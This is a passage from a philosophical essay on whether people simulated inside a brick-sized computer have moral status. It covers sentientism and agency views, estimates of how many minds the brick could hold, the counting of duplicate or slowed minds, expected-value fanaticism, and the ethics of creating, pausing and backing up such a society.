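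He thinks materialists will want a conscious being to respond to its environment in sophisticated ways. A simulated society seems able to meet this condition even if nothing outside the computer can reach it, because its environment is the simulated countryside. When a river floods, the town raises a tax, builds a dyke and appoints a watchman. Someone could insist that an environment has to lie outside the computer, but by that standard a simulated baker who pulls her hand off the stove isn't responding to an environment either. So anyone who thinks the inhabitants are conscious can't easily exclude their society on the grounds that it is sealed off.

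The society's history might matter more. Schwitzgebel mentions Swampman, a creature that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp. Some philosophers think his words would mean nothing because he never learned them. A society that the builders started last week with ready-made archives and memories would have a similar problem, but one that had run for centuries wouldn't. Size also matters, and by Schwitzgebel's method of counting, a village of a thousand people would have about 3 × 10⁸ connections, roughly 1/300,000 as many as a human brain. He doesn't think consciousness requires as many as a human brain has, but he gives no minimum.

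Even if the society is conscious, it is unclear what would be good or bad for it. Schwitzgebel says he doesn't know whether entities of this kind would have rights. These questions hardly matter in deciding whether to put the brick in the furnace, because burning it would kill the inhabitants anyway. They would matter if the builders wanted to give each inhabitant a separate brick, since that could end the society's mind while every inhabitant lived on.

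### Zombies and Vulcans

Any claim that a simulated baker or a whole simulated town has moral status needs an account of what gives it that status. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers distinguishes two views that people often treat as one under the name "sentientism". According to what he calls consciousness sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences of some kind. According to affective sentientism, it must be able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, joy and sorrow. Chalmers is sympathetic to consciousness sentientism, though he doesn't find it obviously correct, and he thinks affective sentientism is nearly obviously false.

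Chalmers tests whether consciousness is necessary for moral status by going back to zombies, which have no experience. In a trolley case with one conscious human on one track and one zombie on the other, he strongly judges that we should save the human. With five zombies he makes the same judgment less strongly. That suggests at most that zombies matter less than conscious humans, so he then puts a single conscious chicken on one track and a whole planet of zombies on the other. Anyone who would save the chicken seems to think that zombies don't matter at all.

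Chalmers's intuitions about the chicken are unclear, but in practice he would kill it, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there were a one in a thousand chance that each zombie mattered as much as a chicken, a planet of eight billion zombies would have an expected weight of eight million chickens. He would also kill it because zombies may be intelligent, rational and able to act on goals. These abilities might give them some moral status without consciousness, just as some people think a tree matters for its own sake.

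To test whether pleasure and pain are necessary, he turns to what he calls philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. They see, hear, think and act consciously, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. No known human being is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, comes closest in lacking bad feelings. She can't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good experiences. A Vulcan can still have projects. She might work to advance science because she judges it important, without enjoying the work or feeling proud of the result.

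Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. In his view, a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's.

Chalmers supports this by imagining humans whose joys and sorrows are extremely faint. If their lives matter as much as anyone's, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling should make a huge difference. If their lives matter much less, then presumably real people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than passionate ones, which he thinks is obviously false. An affective sentientist could reply that moral status has a threshold that any capacity for good or bad feeling crosses. Chalmers is in a weak position to object to thresholds, because he suggests that a being with conscious thought has full moral status. On his own view, removing the last trace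 of conscious thought could make a huge difference too.

The stronger objection to affective sentientism concerns what Vulcans want. The philosopher Declan Smithies argues that beings without good or bad feelings have no real desires and no good reasons to act. He compares them to Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds without wanting to hear anything. Finding another radio doesn't seem to do Radioman any good. Chalmers answers that Vulcans act because they judge that something is worth doing, as a tired parent might get up at night without feeling any pleasure or expecting any later. He adds that neuroscientists attribute "wanting" and "liking" to different brain systems, each of which can operate without the other.

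This reply seems to work against the claim that Vulcans have no desires. Whether their desires matter morally is a separate question, and Chalmers's answer relies mostly on the intuition about the hour's drive. Luke Roelofs proposes, as a compromise, that moral status requires conscious motivation of some kind, which Vulcans have. Chalmers finds this much better but worries about pure thinkers, who would contemplate mathematics with no senses, no feelings and no wish to do anything. He thinks killing one would be a very serious wrong, though he concedes that a pure thinker may at least want to go on thinking.

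Smithies also describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He thinks it clearly lacks moral status, because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is inclined to give the blob partial status but isn't sure. The blob is much like the block of computronium that, according to integrated information theory, might experience an empty expanse while its inhabitants experience nothing. So even if the theory is right, the hardware might have very little moral status.

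### Goals without experience

Jeremy Bentham thought the question about animals was whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer holds that a being without the capacity for suffering or enjoyment has no interests at all. Shelly Kagan disagrees. He thinks the ability to set and pursue goals is enough for a being to count morally, even without any experience, as is the capacity for pleasure and pain. Delon develops this idea in *Agential value* and treats agency as an independent source of both welfare and moral status. Mogensen observes in *Once More Without Feeling* that many philosophers still think consciousness is necessary for moral status, but that the number who disagree seems to be growing. He thinks the debate has neglected the nature of autonomy and its possible links to consciousness.

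We respect people's wishes about things they will never experience, which gives some support to agency as a ground of moral status. If a woman asks her sister to look after her garden when she is dead, the sister has some reason to do it, though the dead woman will feel nothing either way. Her wish seems to matter apart from its effect on her feelings. A sentientist can accept this and say that the wish matters because somebody conscious had it. Chalmers takes this approach, suggesting that consciousness makes it possible for friendship, knowledge or success to mean anything to someone, even though their value may go beyond that of the experiences involved. He calls this explanation speculative, and it would persuade only those who already doubt that anything could matter to a zombie.

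The harder problem for the agency view is defining what counts as a goal. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nobody wrongs it by opening a window. Defenders can require more, such as the ability to compare goals, give some up and plan for the rest. A company can do all this too, and its goals are not simply those of its directors, because it can pursue a policy that none of them wanted. So if agency is enough, the society in the brick might have moral status of its own, whether or not it is conscious.

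### Three bricks

We can compare these views by imagining three bricks. One contains people who think and feel as we do, another contains Vulcans, and the third contains zombies, which are intelligent agents with no conscious experience. The table shows whether each brick's inhabitants would have moral status on each view.

| View | Ordinary people | Vulcans | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective sentientism | Yes | No | No |
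| Consciousness sentientism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agency is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three views protect the ordinary people, so an outsider who is sure that the inhabitants feel pleasure and pain needn't choose between them.

In the Vulcan brick, a baker gets up before dawn because she judges that people ought to have bread. She takes no pleasure in its smell, and if she burns her hand she only notes the damage and treats it. If she could, she would ask outsiders not to burn the brick, because she hasn't finished training her apprentice. An affective sentientist has to say that none of this gives outsiders a reason to spare her for her own sake.

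Suppose the builders permanently removed every good and bad feeling from the ordinary brick but left everyone's memories, thoughts and plans in place. If affective sentientism is right, the removal would wrong these people, but burning the brick the next morning would not wrong them further. This is hard to accept, because it treats the loss of feeling as the end of the person. Losing all consciousness seems much more like dying. The example supports Chalmers's view that Vulcans have moral status, but it does not show that zombies do.

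The zombie brick matters most to people who doubt premise 2. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, every society that runs on ordinary digital hardware is a society of zombies. A sentientist who agrees with him has no reason to protect the inhabitants for their own sake. But someone who thinks agency is enough for moral status can agree with Seth about consciousness and still accept premise 3 and object to the furnace, provided the inhabitants really have goals. Seth himself allows that a computer might have real intelligence.

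Under the agency view, some of the town's residents might lack moral status. If Block is right that a machine which looks up its replies doesn't think, the baker who runs on a lookup table has no goals either, even though she talks about her plans for the shop.

Chalmers would probably protect the ordinary people and the Vulcans equally. He is somewhat attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full status, though he expects challenges to both claims. He is inclined to think that the zombies have no moral status, but his hesitation over the planet and the chicken suggests that he wouldn't burn the block simulating them just to heat a room.

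### No relevant difference

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza try to avoid choosing between these views. They use "AI" for artificial beings with humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering, so Vulcans and zombies don't qualify. They argue as follows.

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
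2. Some possible AIs don't differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. So some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is hard to reject without making ethics arbitrary. Under that premise, anyone who would burn the brick but not a village must name a difference that justifies treating them differently. Saying that the brick's inhabitants are only simulated isn't enough without explaining why that matters.

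Premise 2 is deliberately modest, because it requires only that some such AI is possible. That AI might be a brain that engineers grow from living cells, which neither Searle nor Seth would have to regard as unconscious. The premise therefore does little to show that the brick's inhabitants have moral status. That requires the stronger claim that these particular computed people don't differ from human beings in any relevant way. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow for a version that covers beings in simulated worlds, but their argument can't settle the dispute with a biological naturalist, who will answer that the inhabitants lack experience and that this is a highly relevant difference.

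Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. This view mainly challenges people who grant that the inhabitants think and feel as we do but still give them less weight. In support, they note that the well-known modern secular accounts all appeal to such properties, including rationality, suffering and relationships. They also think that good science fiction leads readers to the same conclusion. The appeal to fiction is weaker, because a novelist who describes a robot's loneliness has already told the reader that the robot feels something.

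Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that torturing an intelligent, conscious alien without a compelling reason would be grossly wrong, whatever its species or community. This is their answer to the view that morality holds only among those who have agreed to live by shared rules, and to the view that our obligations weaken with distance and don't extend beyond our species. They also imagine a society in which some members have artificial brains without they or their friends knowing it, and argue that treating these people as having lower moral status once the truth came out would be a cruel mistake.

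The hidden artificial people aren't quite comparable to the brick's inhabitants, because they already have jobs and friends among us, whereas the inhabitants have no relationship with outsiders. The alien case is closer, since it also involves no prior relationship. Moral status is also different from special obligations. A father owes his own daughter more than he owes the girl next door, but both girls have the same moral status. Similarly, outsiders may owe their families more than they owe the inhabitants, even if their moral status is the same.

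Species membership is a hard standard to apply inside the simulation. Suppose a baker there is an emulation of a woman who once lived in Leeds, while her husband's ancestors all lived in the simulation. If only human beings have full moral status, we have to decide whether the baker stopped being human when technicians scanned her brain, and whether her husband was ever human. They have the same kinds of worries and memories, and may not know which of them has ancestors outside.

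## How many lives the brick holds and how much they weigh

The case for sparing the brick seems to get stronger as the number of people like the baker inside it rises, whether or not she still counts as human. That number depends on how much computing the brick can do and on what counts as one person.

### Dividing a brick by a brain

A standard British brick has a volume of about 1,430 cubic centimetres. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would carry out 10²¹ instructions per second. If a sugar cube is one cubic centimetre, a brick of this material would carry out about 1.4 × 10²⁴ instructions per second.

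Estimates of a human brain's computing power vary widely. One estimate, extrapolated from a well-understood piece of the retina, is 10¹⁴ operations per second. Bostrom estimates 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Carlsmith uses about 10¹⁵, treating the brain as roughly like an artificial neural network.

At Carlsmith's figure the brick holds 1.4 billion people, about the population of India. At 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain it holds 14 million, and at 10¹⁴ it holds 14 billion, more than the population of the Earth. Even 10¹⁷ may be too low if a faithful emulation has to include the chemistry inside each synapse. These counts are also based on one of Drexler's instructions per operation in the brain estimates, but an operation might take several.

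Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. The brick would need between two and about 2,200 years to do this. If the builders encrypted the society and this slowed the computing by a factor of 4,000, the brick could hold only about 350,000 people living at normal speed.

### Memory, scenery and heat

The brick must also store its inhabitants' memories. At ten bits for each of a brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections, each person needs about 10¹⁵ bits. Storing 1.4 billion people would require one bit in every cubic nanometre of the brick, a volume that holds fewer than 200 atoms in diamond. That would leave no room for processors, so the population would have to be lower.

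The simulated world might take surprisingly little computing power. Bostrom points out that the program can leave out the inside of the Earth, compress distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant noticed a mistake, the program could edit her memory or go back a few seconds and try again. Most of the computation would then go into simulating brains. Computers are the exception, because the program would have to simulate them down to their logic gates. If the inhabitants built their own computronium and filled it with people, those people would draw on the same supply of computing power as everyone else.

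Heat is a much tighter limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If every operation erases one bit, the brick gives off at least 4 kilowatts, more than an electric kettle. A bare brick would have to glow red to lose that much heat, and because the minimum heat per erasure rises with temperature, it would get hotter still. Running the brick for a year would take as much energy as nearly three tonnes of petrol contain.

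Drexler's design would need far more power than the minimum. He estimated about 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt, which comes to 100 kilowatts per cubic centimetre and 143 megawatts for the brick. Without an enormous cooling system, the brick would vaporise. Bostrom notes that the sugar cube's size doesn't include its cooling and power supply.

A brick that is warm to the touch can shed perhaps 20 watts. At Drexler's efficiency, this supports 200 people if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing needs is right, and two people if a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second. The builders could run all 1.4 billion people on 20 watts by slowing them down, but a day inside would take nearly 20,000 years outside. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle do better, though they save energy partly by running slowly. If the thought experiment includes a cooling pipe that carries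 no information, the brick can support more people.

### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human being, though computing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least on the estimates above. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation on 3,503 linked computers with a theoretical peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, slightly above the top of Bostrom's range. The model had up to 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a person has, but its wiring came from brain scans too coarse to show individual connections, so it wasn't a copy of anyone's mind. Detailed wiring diagrams exist only for much smaller amounts of brain tissue, such as the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons (published in 2024), and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025). A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons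 as the fly's, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection works. The population figures therefore assume that somebody has learned to emulate a human brain, which is a harder problem than building the brick.

### Many people on the same circuits

Dividing the brick's capacity by what one brain needs assumes that each share of the computing belongs to one person. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, lists other things one might count, including the total computation, the welfare it produces and its effect on society. He mostly counts individuals by their roles in relationships. If one AI model on one cluster of chips acted as a virtual friend to a hundred users, he would count a hundred friends. This method would count the town's baker as one individual because her customers deal with her as one.

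Shiller also roughly scores how much of a mind a system seems to have, giving it one to three points for each of five traits, such as stable goals or the ability to learn. He squares the total and divides by 225, so a system with ten points counts for about twice as much as one with seven. An ordinary inhabitant would earn the full 15 points. The baker who runs on a lookup table would probably earn them too, because Shiller asks only whether a system appears to have goals. The score can't be used to decide what a mind is, since he chose observable traits so that forecasters could leave that question open.

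A count based on hardware could give a very different number. Chips that run chatbots often interleave the calculations for many conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, supposes that the calculations for one conversation would produce a conscious mind if they ran alone. When they are interleaved, he argues, one can coherently say either that the cluster of chips contains many minds or that it contains at most one. He sees no clear way to decide between them.

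The stored-program brick raises the same problem, because the same circuits update one of the baker's neurons and then one of the weaver's. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a mind "enbrained" to the degree that dedicated pieces of hardware carry out its main functions. Human minds are fairly enbrained, since the same visual cortex processes a person's vision for decades. A mind on an ordinary computer isn't, and Shiller suggests that this could affect which mental states belong to whom. An outsider could count the people in the neuromorphic brick by counting patches of hardware, but this wouldn't work for the stored-program brick, because no part of it belongs to any one person.

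It is hard to believe that the whole town is one person, because the baker can't remember what the weaver had for breakfast unless the weaver tells her. A single mind spread across the town would be unaware of nearly all its own thoughts. Someone who believes minds need dedicated hardware would do better to say that the stored-program brick contains no minds, which is an objection to premise 2 rather than a way of counting minds.

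In some cases, there may be no exact number of people to count. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind based on a science fiction novel. It lies between a group of communicating individuals and one mind spread over many places, and is neither definitely one person nor definitely several. If the brick's inhabitants began to share thoughts directly, their number might become indefinite in the same way.

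### Two identical towns

Suppose the builders fill the brick with two identical towns of 700 million people each. Both start from the same state, and neither contains any randomness, so they stay in step. Whenever a baker in one town burns her hand, so does her counterpart in the other. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether this would be one pain or two. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification.

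Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, and under Unification nothing anyone did could cause pain. Unification also implies that your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state found nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

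He also argues that counting identical experiences only once would undermine our reason for trusting measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers will mismeasure any quantity, and we trust our measurements because accurate ones are far more common. Under that rule, each possible reading would occur just once, however many observers got it, so no reading would be more common than another.

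The argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because Duplication has trouble with infinity too. If there is already an infinite amount of pain, one more burned hand doesn't increase the total. But under Duplication, the burn at least creates a pain that wouldn't otherwise have existed, and this seems enough to make causing it wrong.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. If you begin as one of these brains, you don't move across the table at any point, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every stage two lumps of brain matter are working, and each can have its own experience.

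If Unification is true, an outsider could burn one of two identical bricks without ending any experience, as long as the other kept running. If Duplication is true, the fire would end 1.4 billion streams of experience. Someone who accepts Duplication could still think that each baker survives in her double, since Bostrom leaves open how many persons there are. Her survival might make the fire less bad than burning a unique society, but a famine in both towns would still be as bad as two famines.

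If the builders run the same year twice, computing every step again, Duplication suggests that the baker's toothache in March happens twice, even though she remembers only one March. Live reruns differ in this respect from the replays that merely copy stored states.

### Splitting the wires

Bostrom next asks when a second mind would begin. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Somebody draws an imaginary plane lengthwise through every wire, slides a thin sheet of insulation along it, and pulls the two halves apart. If they do the same to every gate and memory cell, the result is two computers running the same program.

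Drawing the plane does nothing, and pulling the halves apart only separates two systems that already work independently. So the second mind must begin when the insulation goes in, even though no current was crossing the plane. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone around through the lower half, which the insulation now prevents. According to this argument, the builders could double the brick's population by adding enough insulating film.

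This conflicts with Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on a system's physical activity. The current flows in the same way just before and just after the insulation is added. If the two insulated halves contain two minds, then on Maudlin's principle the thick wires already contained two minds. Doubling the thickness of every wire would then double the population. Bostrom avoids this result because the halves of an undivided wire can't respond independently, but he has to accept that the number of minds depends on whether a different current could have flowed.

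Something similar applies to redundant circuits. Suppose the builders run every calculation on three circuits and compare the answers to catch mistakes. If the circuits compare answers after each tiny step, Bostrom would count one mind, since a single gate does far too little to support an experience. As the time between comparisons grows, fragments of extra experience begin to appear. If the circuits compared answers only once a year, there would be three bakers for most of that year.

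Bostrom also thinks there can be a fraction of a mind. He considers a series of computers with less and less reliable gates. The first computer's gates give the right output 99 per cent of the time and the last computer's gates produce only noise, but by luck no gate makes an error in any of the runs. The first computer runs the program and the last one doesn't. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls along the series, so that a system could support 0.85 of a mind. The difference between 1 and 0.85 would be of the same kind as the difference between two people in pain and one. He finds it implausible that experience stops at some exact level of reliability, and he doesn't think that it becomes fainter either.

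This gives opponents of Chalmers another way to describe the patient whose neurons are replaced by chips. If her experience decreased in quantity while its quality stayed the same, she would notice no change. Bostrom says this undermines one argument for the view that a silicon brain would be conscious, but that the view may still be right.

Fractional minds are hard to deal with in ethics. An outsider might claim to have relieved 15 per cent of a famine by fitting less reliable gates, though every inhabitant was exactly as hungry as before. Nobody stops suffering when the number of sufferers falls from 1 to 0.85, as somebody does when it falls from 2 to 1. Bostrom mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the program runs, which seems easier to accept.

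### Fast lives and slow ones

If the society runs at 1,000 times normal speed, a year inside takes under nine hours outside. But each inhabitant then needs 1,000 times as much computing per second, so the brick can run only 1.4 million people instead of 1.4 billion. At either speed, it produces about 1.4 billion years of life for every year outside.

The view that speed doesn't matter rests on the idea that a pain is worse the longer it feels, which Mogensen (2023) disputes in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He doesn't claim to have proved that time on an outside clock matters instead, but he finds that more plausible than it first appears. If outside time is what matters, the slow, crowded brick contains 1,000 times as much suffering as the fast one.

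Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record the brain of a woman named Simone throughout her life. After her death, people run simulations of that life, some taking less than an hour and others decades. Each simulation performs the same computation. It seems obvious that they all contain the same amount of pain, since Simone could never tell which one she was in.

He replies that we can't say whether two experiences are indistinguishable until we decide which moments of each to compare. If we compare them by the outside clock, Simone is a child in one simulation while she is old in another. If we compare them by how much of her life has passed, we have already assumed that the outside clock is irrelevant. Being able to match up the moments in some way isn't enough either. A mind with almost no memory could feel a constant pain for one second or for two, and every moment of the longer pain would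 match a moment of the shorter one, even though two seconds of pain is surely worse.

This is a good objection to relying on indistinguishability, but it doesn't show that slowing a computer makes pain worse. The two-second pain involves more of the mind's history than the one-second pain, whereas slowing the simulation spreads the same history over more outside time. The inhabitants' clocks would show two seconds passing during the longer pain, but still only one during the slowed one-second pain.

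Measuring suffering by the outside clock also gives odd results when a computer pauses. If the builders stop the brick for a century while the baker has a toothache, presumably she doesn't suffer for a century. But the simplest way to run a digital computer at half speed is to make it wait after each step. Anyone who says that half speed doubles her pain must explain why thousands of tiny pauses count when one long pause doesn't. They might answer that only the time spent carrying out each step counts, but then her suffering would depend on how quickly a transistor switches.

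Carlsmith describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which police leave a digital copy of a criminal in isolation, running at a thousand years per minute, and go home for Christmas. If they return after 24 hours, more than a million years have passed for him, but only a day by the outside clock. Mogensen can reply that such a punishment may be bad for reasons besides its duration. He also argues that even if a mind sped up a millionfold has many more separate moments of pain, this makes the pain a million times worse only on very speculative assumptions about how experience fills time. But most people would think a measure was badly wrong if it implied that the prisoner's punishment was light.

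### Minds that can't tell themselves apart

Brian Tomasik's Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, from Reducing Suffering, would settle many of these cases. It gives equal weight to minds that can't tell themselves apart from the inside. A mind can't feel how thick its wires are, so thickness shouldn't matter. Nor should it matter whether its memories are stored on a disk or a magnetic tape.

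Some of the results are harder to accept. A mechanical device that carries out one step of your mind's program every million years would deserve the same weight as you. So might a program that stores the position of every particle in your body as a list of numbers and keeps updating it. Tomasik has trouble accepting the particle program because its updates look so unlike thinking. But he points out that real particles also follow simple rules without thinking, and that a mind appears only when we look at the larger pattern.

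We also can't use the principle to work out how many minds there are. Applying it means asking whether "you" can tell which brain you are, and that question assumes we already know how many of you there are. Nobody inside the computer would notice the insulation going in, but Tomasik argues that it could still make a difference, because consciousness needn't be conserved as mass is, and one mind could become two without noticing.

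In 2016 Tomasik called the criterion slightly inadequate. He found it difficult to say what telling two minds apart involves, since a person who can't speak or press a button may still have some sense of which mind is hers. The criterion also applies only to versions of the same person. You can easily tell yourself apart from a farmer in Mexico by checking whether you know calculus, but the farmer still matters. The criterion could therefore support giving equal weight to the baker and her exact double, but it doesn't apply to the baker and the weaver.

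### Expected lives

An outsider who isn't sure that the inhabitants are conscious can multiply their number by her credence, or how likely she thinks it is that they matter. A billion inhabitants at a credence of 1 per cent come to ten million expected lives. Godfrey-Smith accepts a credence of 10 per cent for humanlike experience in a simulation, and at that level 1.4 billion inhabitants come to 140 million expected lives.

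Many people would put the figure well above 1 per cent. Most participants in the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) leaned towards thinking that computers could in principle have subjective experience. But they were experts on digital minds, who may be more inclined than other people to believe in them, and any digital minds that are possible may be nothing like the baker.

Even strong doubts about counting can leave a large expected number of lives. Suppose the outsider is 90 per cent sure that the stored-program brick holds at most one mind. The other 10 per cent still gives her 140 million expected lives, before she allows for her doubts about consciousness. Shiller finds the same pattern in his forecasts, where the typical scenario contains mostly virtual companions and similar systems, but the average depends heavily on unlikely scenarios with enormous populations, including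 people in simulations.

Each inhabitant might also count for more than one ordinary person. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some digital minds could be like Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", which gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. But emulated villagers have no greater capacity for happiness than the villagers they copy.

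Counting expected lives can hide the risk of protecting something that doesn't matter. Carlsmith warns of this risk with the example of somebody who saves two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child. Suppose an outsider has a 1 per cent credence that the simulated people in the brick matter morally, and she can save either the brick or five villagers. If she multiplies the brick's population by 1 per cent, she gets more than five expected lives, so she saves the brick. There is then a 99 per cent chance that five people have died to save circuitry with no moral status.

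### Tiny chances of enormous numbers

If a 1 per cent chance counts, a chance of one in a trillion seems to count too. Suppose a stranger holds up a clay brick and says it contains 10³⁰ people. A listener might think the probability is only 10⁻¹⁵, but that still leaves 10¹⁵ expected lives, far more than the population of the Earth. She would have to put protecting the brick ahead of almost everything else. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical, because it lets tiny probabilities of huge numbers determine every choice.

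The problem gets even worse if the number of minds can be infinite. A forum post, *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value*, describes a program that offers a separate virtual machine for every real number. Seen through the program's interface, a finite computer then hosts infinitely many minds. Any credence above zero that these minds matter morally gives them infinite expected value.

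Part of the answer is that a mind has to do some computing. In a finite time, the program can run only finitely many of its virtual machines, so the rest hold no minds. Physics limits the clay in a similar way. Bostrom cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's upper bound of about 10³¹ bits of memory for a one-kilogram computer. At 10¹⁵ bits per person, a kilogram can't hold more than 10¹⁶ people at once. The stranger's claim is therefore impossible if current physics and this estimate of memory are right, though a fanatic can still assign a small credence to their being wrong.

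A second reply is that far-fetched possibilities come in opposing pairs. The clay might contain people who would die if it burned, or people in agony whom the fire would release. With no evidence for either, the two possibilities may cancel out. But outsiders know that the special brick runs a society of people with plans, so they have at least some reason to think that most of its inhabitants want to go on living.

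The outsider could also ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in 10,000. But if she does this for 20,000 bricks, each with an independent one in 20,000 chance that somebody loaded a society into it, and burns them all, she will probably burn at least one society. This problem arises when she is unsure what the builders did. When she is unsure whether any program can be conscious, the chances aren't independent, because either all the loaded bricks could contain minds or none could. A threshold is therefore easier to defend for philosophical doubts, though where to set it is still arbitrary.

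Rejecting fanaticism altogether also leads to a problem. If people could either save one person for certain or take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten, most would take the chance. They would probably also accept a chance a thousandth smaller than that to save a hundred. If they keep accepting such offers, they end up with a tiny chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a chance to save ten times as many people because the odds are very slightly worse.

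The worry about tiny credences applies to somebody who gives the brick's inhabitants one chance in a trillion of being conscious, but not to somebody who gives them a 1 per cent chance, since people routinely take precautions against smaller risks than that. Carlsmith says that the exact credences can matter in such trade-offs and that we should sharpen them where we can. For 1.4 billion inhabitants, a credence of 1 per cent gives 14 million expected lives, and a credence of one in a million gives 1,400. It is hard to see what evidence an outsider could use to choose between these credences.

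## What outsiders may do with the brick

An outsider who grants that the inhabitants have moral status must still work out what this forbids. Burning the brick would kill them, but outsiders could also wrong them by creating them carelessly or using their lives to answer questions.

### Starting the society

In *Reality+*, Chalmers points out that cosmologists simulate the history of galaxies without asking an ethics board, and he thinks simulating the evolution of plants would be little different. In his view, ethical questions begin when a simulation includes minds. He imagines an intelligence agency that simulates human beings with working brains and tortures them to learn how people react. If the simulated people can suffer, he thinks this is horrific.

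Most builders would have milder plans, and it is harder to say whom those builders wrong. The baker wouldn't exist if they hadn't started the society, so starting it didn't make her worse off. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that creating someone can still wrong them. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company creates her because she will be useful, knowing that testing will harm her and that the harm will mostly benefit others. Ordinary parents don't do this, so one can condemn the company without condemning parenthood.

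The company could reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that the alternative was no life at all. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from Schwitzgebel. Helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't make it permissible to punch her in the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch does harm. The comparison is imperfect because the pay rise didn't depend on the punch, whereas Emma's existence may depend on the testing. It fits the brick better, because the builders design the inhabitants' bodies as well as their world and could probably have given the baker much the same life without toothache. Gualeni (2021) likewise notes in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes* that software developers have more control over what they create than parents do.

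Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that creators should design and treat minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. They add that we should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its creation, since a builder could design a miserable mind to approve.

A builder could also wrong the inhabitants by starting the simulation with a complete town, memories included, to save time. A baker in that town may then grieve for a mother who never lived.

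### Pausing is not deleting

If the builders stop the brick at noon on a Monday, keep its memory intact and restart it a century later, the baker finishes reaching for her loaf. Her friends stopped and restarted with her, so she has not lost them to the passing years, as someone waking from a long coma might. It is hard to see how the pause has wronged anyone inside.

A pause differs from a sudden deletion because the baker can afterward go on to sell the loaf, train her apprentice and grow old. Nobody inside would notice either one, so the fact that a pause goes unnoticed does not show that it is harmless. Bostrom and Shulman compare emulating a person to resuming consciousness after a coma, and hold that even moving a mind to another computer can preserve what matters in survival.

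A pause can turn into a deletion. Suppose the builders save the society on a disk, put it in a cupboard and never restart it, and the disk eventually decays. The inhabitants lose their future once nobody can recover the data, but the builders may have done wrong earlier, when they stopped looking after the disk. The builders' intentions also matter, so stopping the brick to move it away from a flood is very different from stopping it to wipe it.

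Even a temporary pause can leave the inhabitants worse off if their total running time is limited, for example because the battery slowly loses charge. In other circumstances, they might want to be paused. For example, the virtual home in *Secure homes for digital people* could pause its owner until the computing power she needs becomes available.

### Copies and backups

Copying a running society creates a second population, so the questions about creation arise again. Bostrom and Shulman accept Duplication, so on their view copying a town during a famine doubles the suffering. A backup that nobody runs adds no experience and protects the inhabitants against accidents.

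Restoring a backup would be a serious matter in most simulations, but less so in a sealed brick with no randomness, where the same events would happen again. Suppose the builders save the society in March, a fault wipes the brick in September, and they restart it from the March copy. The baker loses six months, and her daughter, who was born in June, no longer exists. When the restarted society reaches June, the baker gives birth to an identical girl. Whether this girl is her daughter or an exact double is a question about personal identity, but nobody's life takes a different course. If the builders change anything before restarting, the daughter may never be born.

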